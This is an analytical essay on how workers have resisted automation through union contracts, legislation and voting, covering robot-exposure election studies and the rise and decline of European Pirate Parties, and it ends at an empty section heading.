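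Cargo traffic grew so much in the early 1960s that the pay guarantee was hardly tested. Shipping containers then removed far more work than the 1960 negotiators had expected. The West Coast union struck for 134 days in 1971–72, partly over who would pack and unpack containers, and won a new pay guarantee. In 2008 it accepted the employers' right to automate terminals, again in return for benefits and a claim on the remaining work. The union has therefore won compensation several times, but it has not stopped employers from bringing in machines.

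East Coast dockworkers have tried harder to block automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), already had a contract that prohibited fully automated terminals, and in 2024 it demanded a ban on partial automation too. About 45,000 members struck on October 1, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They went back to work after three days, having been offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, but the dispute over automation remained unsettled. In December, President-elect Trump publicly supported the union. The union and the port employers reached a deal in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun, and members ratified it in February.

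The ILA's contract, which runs to September 2030, keeps the ban on full automation but lets employers introduce semi-automated equipment under agreed conditions. For example, terminals that add semi-automated cranes must add at least one union job per crane. Trump's support makes it hard to know how much a strike threat would have achieved alone.

After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's writers won a contract under which text produced by AI does not count as literary or source material. A writer who adapts existing material may receive less pay and a lesser credit than one who writes an original script, so without this clause a studio could have generated a rough draft with AI and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The contract did not prohibit studios from using AI, but it required them to disclose when material given to writers came from AI and barred them from forcing writers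 to use it. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

The agreement did not settle whether studios may train AI models on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to challenge the practice. The contract lasted three years, so the writers had to bargain again in 2026. Contract terms generally last only as long as the union can defend them, and they don't protect people outside it.

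### Laws

Laws can protect workers who have no union, but far more people have to agree to them. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, when there was widespread fear that computers and automatic machinery would cause mass unemployment. Its members included the autoworkers' leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. The commission reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but not the need for work, and that weak demand explained most of the recent unemployment. It recommended creating public jobs, starting with half a million, for people who could not find other work, along with more free education and a guaranteed minimum income.

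Unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent by then, and Congress did not enact the jobs program or the income guarantee at the time. Unions had gained seats on an official body and recognition of the problem, a result close to what Gamson called co-optation. An earlier law, the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, had done more by paying for retraining, partly in response to worries about automation. But as the job market improved, the program shifted toward young and poor people who had not lost jobs to automation.

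California's truck drivers came closer to a direct restriction on automation. In 2023, after a campaign by the Teamsters union, large majorities in both chambers of the legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that the state's motor vehicle department already had the power to regulate such trucks. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would let companies test and operate heavy trucks without a driver.

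Most bills about AI and layoffs have been more modest. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Labor Department on layoffs caused by AI, but would not prevent or delay any layoff. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025. California's legislature went further and passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire a worker. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its restrictions too broad.

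Even requiring employers to report layoffs caused by automation may reveal little. In March 2025 New York added a question about AI and automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, and in the first months no employer cited either as a cause. AI may have displaced few workers, or companies may have preferred to give another reason. A law that applies only when an employer admits to replacing people with AI would be easy to avoid.

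### When the power to stop work is enough

These cases broadly support the idea that workers who can halt production win contracts more often than laws. Dockworkers and writers could impose heavy losses on a small group of employers, who could end them by signing a contract. The Teamsters could not impose such losses on driverless-truck companies, which employ few of the union's members, so they needed a law, which required a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature. But these are prominent disputes, and the many unions that struck over machines and won nothing are easier to overlook.

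The power to disrupt the economy can also hurt a group, because the government may take the decision away from it. Locomotive firemen had shoveled coal on steam engines, and their union kept them on diesel engines, which burned none. A national rail strike would have done enormous damage, so in 1963 Congress blocked one and sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators allowed railroads to phase out about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service.

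For years, British newspaper printers resisted computerized typesetting by using their power to stop an edition within hours. In January 1986 they went on strike against Rupert Murdoch's company, which had secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London and arranged for other workers to run it. The company kept publishing its papers, more than 5,000 strikers lost their jobs, and the strike collapsed after a year.

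Some workers have won laws in addition to contracts, and others have won laws without striking. Hollywood's actors won rules on digital replicas in their 2023 strike settlement. The following year their union backed a California law, AB 2602, which voids certain vaguely worded contracts that let a company use a replica in place of the performer. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy, and the state's social workers' association supported the ban. The therapists had not threatened to strike. A licensing system already restricted who could practice, and they could argue that the ban protected patients without relying on sympathy for their jobs.

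The printers' defeat suggests a more exact version of the rule, which is that the outcome depends on whether an employer can operate without the workers. A new machine may make this possible. Hobsbawm also noticed that employers tended to introduce machines in prosperous years, when displaced workers could find other jobs and few people resisted. By the time a slump made the losses painful, new workers were already running the machines, and the old ones no longer had any work to withhold.

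## Whether displaced workers vote on technology

Workers who can no longer stop production can still vote, and many of them blame machines. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were unemployed but able to work. About 35 percent said one reason they were out of work was that technology had replaced jobs, and 32 percent cited jobs going overseas. In a 2017 Pew Research Center poll, 58 percent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

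No large party in the United States or Western Europe has formed around that demand, partly because few voters consider the issue a priority. In the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

Robots could still affect elections if the people they harm vote differently without mentioning robots. To test this, researchers have to work out which voters robots have harmed, and the voters themselves may not know.

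### How researchers measure exposure

The International Federation of Robotics counts industrial robots by country and industry, but not by town, so the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a way to estimate how strongly robots affect each region. They multiply each industry's share of the region's jobs at an earlier date by the number of robots the industry has since added nationwide per 1,000 workers. The region's exposure is the sum of these figures.

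Suppose, with invented numbers, that carmakers nationwide add 20 robots per 1,000 workers and food processors add 2, while other industries add none. Region A once had 30 percent of its jobs in car making and 10 percent in food processing. Region B had 5 percent and 20 percent.

| Invented example | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| From car making | 0.30 × 20 = 6.0 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 |
| From food processing | 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 |
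| Exposure (robots per 1,000 workers) | 6.2 | 1.4 |

The calculation uses the past mix of jobs because robots change the present one. If robots had already replaced the workers in region A's car plants, current figures would make the region look safe.

Comparing votes in A and B could still mislead. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and good times tend to help mainstream parties, so a boom in car making could hide some of the robots' effect. Strong unions might also affect both robot purchases and votes. Researchers therefore predict each region's exposure from the number of robots the same industries added in other countries. If foreign carmakers added 15 robots per 1,000 workers and foreign food processors added 3, region A's predicted exposure would be 4.8 and region B's 1.35. They then use only the differences in actual exposure that these predictions explain. Foreign firms'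 purchases reflect advances in robots that are available everywhere, and local politics in region A should not influence them.

The method can fail if something else hits the same industry in many countries at once. A worldwide slump in car sales would hurt region A more than region B, and researchers could mistake the slump's effect on votes for the effect of robots.

### Robots and the 2016 US election

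Frey and colleagues estimated how much exposure to robots grew between 2011 and 2015 in 722 local labor markets. They compared this with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a Republican gain about 2 percentage points larger. The figure fell to about 0.5 points when they compared only counties in the same state and accounted for differences in education, race, unemployment, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other factors. On that estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure would have moved toward Donald Trump by about a third of a point more than one at the 25th percentile.

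They then tried to isolate cause in two ways. First, they combined each area's mix of jobs in 1980 with American robot figures and estimated an effect of 1.3 points per robot. This avoids problems from recent changes in local employment, but a boom or slump in an American industry could still affect both robots and votes. Second, they replaced the American robot figures with European ones, which should deal with that problem. However, with all the controls included, European adoption hardly predicted American exposure, and the resulting estimate of 6.8 points was too imprecise to rule out zero.

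The study's best-known claim is that robots may have decided the election. Using the 1.3-point estimate, Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had grown 95 percent less. Her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 percentage points. With the 0.5-point estimate, only Michigan changes and Trump still wins. The evidence reasonably supports a link between robots and Trump's vote, but it only weakly supports the claim that robots put him in office.

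It may also apply more to car making than to automation generally. In their research review, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) note that the car industry has more than 70 percent of the robots in these data.

Whether or not automation helped Trump win votes, his voters had not asked him to restrict robots. Frey and colleagues observe that he "barely mentioned technology at all". He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which automation had eliminated.

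### Robots and the radical right in Europe

The European evidence is stronger. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 national elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It compared regions only within the same country and election, so a national scandal or recession could not by itself produce the result. Robot adoption in other European countries strongly predicted adoption at home, a link that was weaker in the most demanding American tests.

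Radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote in regions where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between regions. Those parties averaged only 5.7 percent of the vote. Without the robot figures from other countries, the estimated effect was less than half as large, as one would expect if firms buy robots in good times, when fewer people vote for the radical right.

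Anelli and colleagues also examined about 98,000 individual voters. They used employment records from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before the recent spread of robots. They then combined the automation risk of those jobs with the pace of robot adoption in the country to estimate each voter's exposure to automation. Using current jobs would have been misleading, because a man who lost a car-plant job to robots and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would appear to be at low risk.

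On this measure, voters whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 points more likely to support the radical right. The figure was 1.3 points when the researchers based each occupation's risk on what its workers had said about new technology and jobs. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports that in the version published in 2021, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th.

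The main weakness of the individual measure is that age, sex and education affect votes for many reasons besides robots. Less educated voters might favor the radical right for its views on immigration or tradition. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, found that the result held after controlling for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and the effects of globalization. These controls reduce the problem but can't eliminate it.

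Left-wing parties did not benefit from automation, even though workers at risk of it tend to want more redistribution. The 2019 paper found that voters more exposed to robots moved away from the pro-trade left and the pro-market right, with no clear change for the protectionist left. It suggests that promises of compensation had lost credibility as budgets tightened and the main parties' economic policies converged. Automation had also weakened the unions that once connected factory workers to left-wing parties. Some nationalist parties propose taxing companies that adopt robots, but their promises on immigration, trade and national identity are much more prominent.

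Better compensation may not win these voters back. Gallego and Kurer describe a study by Jane Gingrich, which found that workers in routine jobs were no less likely to vote for populist parties in countries with more generous early retirement or more protective labor laws. Gallego and Kurer call it the only careful comparison of its kind, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Some displaced workers stop voting. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to robots. It did not fall in counties more exposed to imports, although the two shocks reduced incomes by similar amounts. Kurer's research in Germany, Britain and Switzerland found that routine workers who still had their threatened jobs were especially likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those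 who became unemployed tended to abstain. A party opposed to automation would therefore have trouble mobilizing the people with the strongest grievance.

### Why voters blame something else

Gallego and Kurer give three reasons why workers may not blame technology for their losses. Technological change is complex and hard to see. People find explanations based on conflict between their own group and outsiders more convincing than impersonal ones. And politicians have reasons to direct attention to trade and immigration, which they can promise to restrict.

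Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that offshoring is politically powerful because, unlike automation, it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. When a factory moves to Mexico, it leaves an empty building, and people can resent its new foreign workforce. If the factory automates instead, it may stay open, keep most of its employees and hire fewer young people.

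Survey data are consistent with workers blaming trade and immigration for the effects of automation. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor tighter limits on immigration. The same pattern held among workers such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs face almost no competition from imports. This is only a correlation, but competition from imports can't easily explain it.

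Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment that tests the idea more directly. Participants had to propose layoffs at a company, and they chose more immigrant workers when the reason was automation than when it was a general "company restructuring", although immigrants had nothing to do with either.

Ignorance alone does not seem to explain misplaced blame. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, told people how automation threatened jobs. The information changed their estimates of the threat but not their politics. It neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for preparing workers for future disruption, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research center on technology and society. People held to their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs, according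 to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

Nicole Wu offers a possible explanation in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (2023). Wu cites a decade of national surveys in which Americans worried about losing jobs to technology but still viewed it favorably. Wu's survey experiment indicates that people respond by supporting restrictions on foreigners, which they think will improve wages and job prospects for workers at home. Someone who likes cheap goods and cash machines may prefer fewer foreign competitors to fewer machines, even after learning that machines do more damage.

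Other experiments have found that fear of automation changes what people want from government, but their results differ on how. Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a reposted column by economists, reports that this fear increased demand for taxes and redistribution. Workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, distinguished between compensating workers and slowing the technology down. Most workers thought new technology at work was beneficial, and few wanted to slow it. The worried minority did want to slow it, but there was little sign that they wanted more compensation.

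Part of the disagreement may come from averaging people who react in opposite ways. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and showed a random selection of them research findings on automation and jobs. The findings reduced people's concern, but the effect on their policy demands depended on their prior beliefs, and some people's demands moved in opposite directions. An experiment can therefore find no average effect even when many participants changed their minds. In the same survey, most people considered automation a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. A movement against automation would have many sympathizers but far fewer people who felt personally threatened.

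A political movement of displaced workers would also face a large group who had gained from technology. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, studied skilled British workers who benefited modestly but steadily as their industries adopted digital technology. These "ordinary winners" outnumber the losers, and Gallego and Kurer report that they became more likely to vote for the governing party, especially when it was center-right. In German regions that adopted more robots, growth in service and professional jobs may even have helped newer left-wing parties, because people in those jobs tend to hold more progressive views.

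### Whether AI is different

Workers who lose their jobs to AI have more obvious people to blame than workers replaced by industrial robots. Few voters could name a company that makes such robots, but the heads of the leading AI companies are famous, and some have predicted large job losses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

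But fame may not be enough, because if Baccini and colleagues are right, voters react most strongly when outsiders benefit from their loss. American campaigners would have to portray AI executives as a distant elite, since most voters don't see them as foreigners. European campaigners could also portray them as foreigners, because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Zhang's results are another reason for caution, because a forecast from an AI company is only information about a risk. The forecast may have more effect once people see layoffs that confirm it, but employers don't always say that AI was the reason, as New York found when it added a question about AI to its layoff form.

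AI also threatens educated workers, who mostly benefited from robots, but so far this does not seem to have pushed them toward redistribution or protest parties. In a study of Western Europe, Lall found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Exposure to robots shows nearly the opposite pattern.

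The difference may partly reflect how the studies measure exposure. Studies of robots count machines that companies have installed. Measures of exposure to AI usually estimate how much of a job AI could do or assist with, so a lawyer who works faster with AI and a translator who loses clients to it can both score highly. If most exposed workers have benefited or expect to, their support for the mainstream right resembles that of Britain's ordinary winners. Lall's result is therefore weak evidence about how people would vote after losing work to AI.

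Consumers' interests may also limit opposition. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 people in the United States and Canada to choose between scenarios in which features such as prices and job losses varied at random. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, especially if they were American Democrats, and prices affected their choices. An AI company can therefore persuade many voters by pointing to cheaper services, though this will matter less to someone who has lost a salary.

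PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a survey that asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. When the researchers grouped people by their answers, a substantial group expected AI both to replace workers and to harm consumers, and these beliefs were already correlated with political preferences. These people are more promising recruits for a movement than people who worry about jobs but enjoy the products.

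The timing of job losses could matter as much as their number. In Kurer's study, workers changed their votes while their jobs were threatened and tended to abstain once they were unemployed. Public forecasts about AI could leave a large group of employed people feeling threatened, including many professionals, who generally vote at higher rates than factory workers and often have associations to lobby for them. However, the routine workers in that study moved toward populist parties that mostly campaigned on issues other than technology, and educated workers who fear AI could also support a party with no plan to restrict it.

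## Why the Pirate Parties rose and declined

Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party in January 2006 to oppose the government's policy on file sharing, in which users copy music, films and other files directly from one another's computers. Sweden already had an active movement around The Pirate Bay, a website that helped people find such files, and Piratbyrån, a loosely organized think tank on copyright (Otjes 2019, *All on the same boat?*). The music and film industries called file-sharers "pirates", and the activists adopted the insult as their name.

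In May 2006 Swedish police raided the facility that hosted The Pirate Bay. Sweden's Pirate Party protested and its membership grew quickly, but it won only 0.6 percent of the vote in that year's general election. New laws then kept the issue in the news. In 2008 the Swedish parliament allowed the signals intelligence agency to monitor internet traffic crossing the country's borders, and in April 2009 a copyright law made it easier for rights holders to identify file-sharers. Later that month a court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay. According to *Are Pirate Parties relevant to European politics?*, an article from the foreign-policy think tank ECFR, 9,000 people joined the party on the day of the verdict.

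Seven weeks later, the Pirates won 7.1 percent of the vote and one seat in the European Parliament election. A treaty change gave them a second seat in 2011. The trial clearly helped, but so did the type of election, since many people vote more freely when they are not choosing a government. In the 2010 national election, the party fell back to 0.65 percent.

### Results in five countries

The Swedish party inspired imitators within weeks of its founding, and by one count 56 Pirate Parties eventually existed. Most never reached 3 percent of the vote in a national or European election. The table shows the five that did best. Elections are national unless marked otherwise.

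| Country | Early result | Most seats | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.6% (2006) | 7.1%, 1 seat and later 2 (2009, European) | 0.1% (2022) |
| Germany | 2.0% (2009) | 7.8%, 20 seats (2012, North Rhine-Westphalia state) | 0.5%, no seats (2024, European) |
| Iceland | 5.1%, 3 seats (2013) | 14.5%, 10 seats (2016) | 3.0%, no seats (2024) |
| Czech Republic | 0.8% (2010) | 10.8%, 22 seats (2017) | 9.0%, 18 seats on a list with the Greens (2025) |
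| Luxembourg | 3.0% (2013) | 6.7%, 3 seats (2023) | 4.9%, no seats (2024, European) |

The German Pirate Party first entered a state parliament in 2011, in Berlin, where it won 8.9 percent of the vote and all 15 of its candidates took seats. The Left Berlin's *Whatever happened to the Pirates?* lists later results in other states, including 8.2 percent in Schleswig-Holstein and 7.8 percent in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state. By 2017 the party had lost every state seat.

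The Icelandic party had different origins. Birgitta Jónsdóttir, a sitting member of parliament, formed it with others in November 2012. She had entered parliament with a party that grew out of the protests after Iceland's banking collapse. The next government then dropped a plan for a new constitution that citizens had helped draft online, and political scandals further damaged trust. Zulianello cites an Icelandic political scientist's view that the Pirates' record 14.5 percent of the vote had little to do with digital rights. The party had campaigned for the new constitution, direct democracy and an end to corruption.

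These parties peaked at very different times, which counts against any explanation based on file sharing alone. Legal streaming services gave people a convenient alternative to The Pirate Bay, which may well have hurt the Swedish party after 2009. But the Icelandic and Czech parties had their best national results in 2016 and 2017, when streaming was already common.

### What Pirate voters wanted

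Early research on Sweden, including *Sailing Along New Cleavages*, found that people voted Pirate because they agreed with the party on its issues. Otjes tested this against the alternative that they were protesting established politicians. The study used six surveys of 43,786 people in 11 countries to estimate how trust in politics and views on privacy were each related to voting Pirate, after accounting for age, sex, education, religion and left-right position.

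Distrust predicted a Pirate vote in every analysis. In the multi-country European surveys, the least trusting people were generally more than ten times as likely to vote Pirate as the most trusting. Opposition to surveillance usually made a smaller difference, and in some analyses no clear difference. Year of birth mattered more than either. By the estimates, hardly anyone born before 1985 voted Pirate.

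The surveys did not test the role of privacy fairly, however. Only the 2014 European election survey included a direct question about it. Another asked whether the government should spend more on the police, which is a poor substitute. Otjes used the direct question to study German and Swedish voters in the 2014 election and found that the strongest supporters of privacy were about 30 times as likely to vote Pirate as its strongest opponents. Distrust made a smaller difference. The estimate for privacy is very rough because few respondents had voted Pirate, and the data are consistent with anything from about 5 to more than 170 times. None of the surveys asked about copyright, the issue that had started the movement.

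In Luxembourg, the evidence for protest voting is clearer. *From Breakthrough to Breakdown?* (Kies and Dumont, 2026) analyzed a 2023 survey in which 1,544 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to vote for each party. People who went on to vote Pirate had given the party an average of 5.4, the lowest rating any party received from its own voters. Those who rated the Pirates highly also tended to give higher ratings to the radical left and the national conservatives, which share almost nothing except their distance from the mainstream.

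Likely Pirate voters in Luxembourg followed the news less than others, felt less able to understand politics and were more inclined to say that it didn't matter whom they voted for. They were no more opposed to surveillance cameras than anyone else. They did favor citizens' assemblies, electronic petitions and similar reforms, so they were not simply rejecting every political option. But these factors together explained only 9 percent of the variation in willingness to vote Pirate, compared with almost 30 percent for the radical left.

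Relying on young voters also left the Pirates vulnerable to low youth turnout. Zulianello compared 13 Pirate results in the European elections of 2009 and 2014 and found that low turnout among people aged 18 to 24 featured prominently in the combinations of conditions associated with very low votes. The better results usually didn't depend on high youth turnout, and came from more complicated combinations of public trust, economic worries and young people's detachment from the established parties.

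### Rivals and movements

Concern about privacy was apparently not enough to sustain the Pirate Parties. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting communications data on a vast scale. *From File Sharing to Free Culture* (Jääsaari and Hildén, 2015) reports that the Pirates hoped to benefit but showed no sign of gaining support before the 2014 European election. In that election, the Swedish party fell to 2.2 percent of the vote and lost both its seats, while the German party won one seat with 1.45 percent.

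*Where have all the Pirates gone?* (2026) examines why most Pirate Parties have shrunk even though surveillance and intellectual property have become more urgent issues since their best years, particularly with the rise of AI. The study compares Spain with Germany and Poland with the Czech Republic. It concludes that the cause was how the Pirates interacted with other parties, social movements and civil society, not what voters wanted. Those interactions created problems for the Pirates over their issues, organization and image.

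Spain and Poland both had large protest movements that might have helped a Pirate Party, but in each country another new party took up the protesters' cause. In Spain, Podemos grew out of protests against austerity and let supporters take part in decisions online. It won 8 percent in the 2014 European election, its first, while the Spanish Pirates won about a quarter of one percent. In Poland, crowds protested in early 2012 against ACTA, an international agreement on enforcing copyright. Palikot's Movement, a new anticlerical party, had entered parliament a few months earlier, and its members wore Guy Fawkes masks in the chamber to oppose the agreement. In 2014 a joint list that included the Polish Pirates won 0.2 percent.

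The German Pirates had less competition at first. openDemocracy's *How the Pirates in Germany have lost their way* notes that their decline became visible in 2013, the year the right-wing Alternative for Germany was founded, and suggests that both parties drew on disillusionment with the old ones. Otjes similarly points out that the radical right in Germany and Sweden mobilized people who distrusted the political elite. The timing is consistent with voters moving from the Pirates to the Alternative for Germany, but doesn't show that they did. Young supporters of internet freedom seem unlikely to support a nationalist party, and many may have gone to the Greens or the left, or stopped voting.

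Established parties also adopted some of the Pirates' positions, as Meguid's theory of accommodation would predict. Jääsaari and Hildén consider the Pirates unusually successful, for such small parties, at influencing policy.

The 2026 study probably separates the influence of voters from that of rivals too sharply. The Pirates gained nothing after the Snowden leaks, which suggests that few people voted on surveillance, even among those who worried about it. This explains why nearly all Pirate Parties were small, but not why the Czech party grew while the Polish one failed. The study's emphasis on rivals is more convincing for that contrast, though comparing two pairs of countries can't rule out the effect of other differences between them.

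### Quarrels over power and money

The Pirates also did themselves a lot of damage. The German party let members vote online on each issue or delegate their vote to someone they trusted, a system known as liquid democracy. The party's members disagreed about whether to keep to digital issues or write a full program, and its leaders quarreled in public. The World (2016) quotes the deputy leader at the time as saying that "aside from personal scandals, we can't seem to manage to communicate anything".

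The Luxembourg party had too little internal democracy, so an excess of it cannot explain the problems of every Pirate Party. It never adopted liquid democracy, and Kies and Dumont describe a formally participatory party dominated by two men, Sven Clement and Marc Goergen. After winning seats in 2018, each submitted more than a tenth of all parliamentary questions, and both had large followings on social media. They were also poorly matched, disagreeing on about a fifth of the questions in an online voter guide in each of 2013, 2018 and 2023, with Goergen more conservative on language and citizenship.

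Their quarrel became public in the summer of 2024, after journalists reported on a project from before the party entered parliament. The party had won €207,000 in contracts, backed by the state and the European Union, to develop an app that taught Luxembourgish to Arabic-speaking asylum seekers. Much of the work went to companies linked to Clement, his co-founder Jerry Weyer and other members. The party finished the app, but auditors found large payments without adequate justification. The responsible agency demanded about €90,000 back, the party refused, and European prosecutors froze €25,000 of the party's assets.

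Clement and Goergen accused each other of bullying, authoritarian behavior and mixing party money with private interests. One of the party's three members of parliament left, followed by about half of its local councillors. The party's poll support fell sharply and later recovered only to its 2013 and 2014 level. The party had already lost votes in the European election that June, but its list had no well-known candidates, so the scandal probably explains much of the later fall.

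The affair was especially harmful because the party had campaigned in 2023 under the slogan "No corruption". *Die Transparenz-Partei scheitert an ihren eigenen Ansprüchen* (2026), an editorial in the Luxembourg newspaper Tageblatt, criticizes the Pirates for now holding their congresses behind closed doors. In August 2026 the party's president told RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Summerinterview* (2026) that members were working well together again. Two months later parliament docked Clement's and Goergen's pay because auditors had found that both spent money meant for their parliamentary work on party activities (Aulner, *Wéinst Ëmgang mat ëffentleche Suen*, 2026).

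New parties often have such troubles, but the Pirates had little outside support to help them recover. Cirhan and Pršín (2025) studied the Czech and Luxembourg parties as examples of organizations with no links to existing parties or social movements. Without those links, it is harder to build a lasting organization. A labor party could rely on trade unions for money, staff and experienced organizers while its leaders fought. The Luxembourg Pirates started in an online forum for computer enthusiasts and had only about 650 members in 2023.

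### The Czech way to survive

Nearly all the Pirate Parties tried to broaden their appeal. Jääsaari and Hildén compared the programs of five parties in 2013 and 2014 and found that all had moved beyond digital rights. The Finns had positions on gambling and euthanasia, and the Germans on immigration and health care. The Czech program mentioned copyright only indirectly. A broader program did not guarantee votes, since the Swedish party also had policies on health care and immigration by 2013 and still lost most of its support.

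In 2017, the Czech party changed its campaign as well as its program. According to the National Democratic Institute, an American organization that supports democracy abroad, the party already had a wide range of policies, but the public still thought of it as a party about the internet. Its leaders recognized that few voters considered digital issues a priority, and they had watched the Czech Greens struggle with a reputation as a single-issue party. The Pirates therefore said little about digital rights, used televised debates to show the rest of their program, and concentrated on transparency and corruption. They won 10.8 percent of the vote and came third.

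After the change, many of the party's original members left because they resented its neglect of the issues that had brought them in. New members replaced them, so the party survived, but with a different purpose. It won three seats in the European Parliament in 2019.

For the 2021 election the Pirates formed an alliance with the Mayors and Independents, a liberal party with strong local roots. The alliance won 37 seats, but only four went to Pirates, because Czech voters can move individual candidates up a list and they heavily favored the Mayors. The Pirates still joined the government, where they took several ministries, including foreign affairs, and responsibility for digital services. They had little bargaining power, though, because their partners had a majority without them.

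The Czech Pirates found that running the state's computer systems was riskier than criticizing them. In July 2024, the ministry run by their leader, Ivan Bartoš, introduced an online system for building permits that worked badly. A party that had attracted people frustrated with those in power was now responsible for a failure in technology, its own subject. It won only 3 of 675 seats in the regional elections that September, the prime minister dismissed Bartoš, and the Pirates left the government.

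The Czech Pirate Party recovered in opposition. In 2025 it ran with the Greens, whose narrow image had once served as a warning, and their joint list won 18 seats. But in the local elections of October 2026 the party won 229 council seats, which its chairman, Zdeněk Hřib, admitted was fewer than four years earlier, according to Domácí Politika's *Hřib přiznal horší výsledek, Piráti mají 229 zastupitelů* (2026). Members said the party had failed in the large cities, above all Prague, where Hřib had once been mayor, according to Novinky's *Piráti řeší nepovedené volby. Emoce cloumají hlavně Prahou*. The Mayors, a former ally, had become more attractive to much the same voters. They came first in Prague with 23 percent, as Prague Daily News' *Prague Elections* (2026) reports, and also won 10 of the 27 Senate seats contested that month.

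Luxembourg's Pirates also broadened their platform. Their first program, in 2009, dealt almost entirely with privacy, copyright, censorship and open government. By 2023 their manifesto ran to more than 150 pages, and Kies and Dumont calculate that only 6 percent of it concerned digital themes. Taxes, housing, transport and health care took up far more space. The two Pirate Parties that still have seats in a national parliament therefore now focus mostly on non-digital issues.

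### Does this refute the idea of a lasting division?

The record since 2009 mostly contradicts the optimistic view that the Swedish vote that year revealed a new political divide over the control of information. Pirate voters stood out more for their youth and distrust than for their views on digital rights, and after 2009 the parties did best when they campaigned on other issues. Record companies had a strong and lasting interest in copyright, but most people who copied songs never cared enough about it for it to decide their vote for long.

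Otjes suggests that the Pirates may have come too early. If their natural supporters were people who grew up with the internet, their potential should increase as that generation makes up more of the electorate. By 2026 large numbers of people born after 1985 were old enough to vote, yet the Pirates had lost ground in most countries. In Luxembourg, Kies and Dumont found that age no longer predicted who voted Pirate in 2023 once they accounted for other factors. Young people may have been more willing to try a new party, whatever it stood for.

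The early Greens provide a better defense of the idea that the Pirate Parties represented a real political division. Burkart argues in *Pirate Politics* that the two movements share a moral outlook, since the Greens defend the natural environment as common property and the Pirates defend culture and the internet in the same way. The Greens also looked weak at first. The West German party won 1.5 percent in its first national election, in 1980, entered parliament in 1983 and lost all its western seats in 1990. That defeat did not begin a lasting decline, as the party returned four years later and joined the national government in 1998. The Greens also broadened their program, so a party's decision to do this does not prove that the division it was founded on was imaginary.

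But the Greens broadened without giving up their issue. Voters who worried about the environment still thought of them first, whereas the Czech Pirates won their best national result by talking about digital rights as little as possible. The Greens also grew out of established protest groups, many of them opposed to nuclear power. Reactors stay in place for decades, which gave these groups a lasting reason to organize, while the dispute over file sharing faded once people could stream music cheaply. The Greens recovered faster too, and the German party was in government eighteen years after its founding, while the Swedish Pirates were winning very few votes twenty years after theirs.

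The division may still exist without a party of its own. Politicians still fight over surveillance and copyright, often with members of the same party on opposite sides. This would support only a much weaker form of the claim. The Pirates' experience also does not show what would happen with a technology that changed people's incomes, as factories did. Copying a film saved someone the price of a ticket, but few people's livelihoods depended on it.

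## What internet-freedom campaigns changed in law

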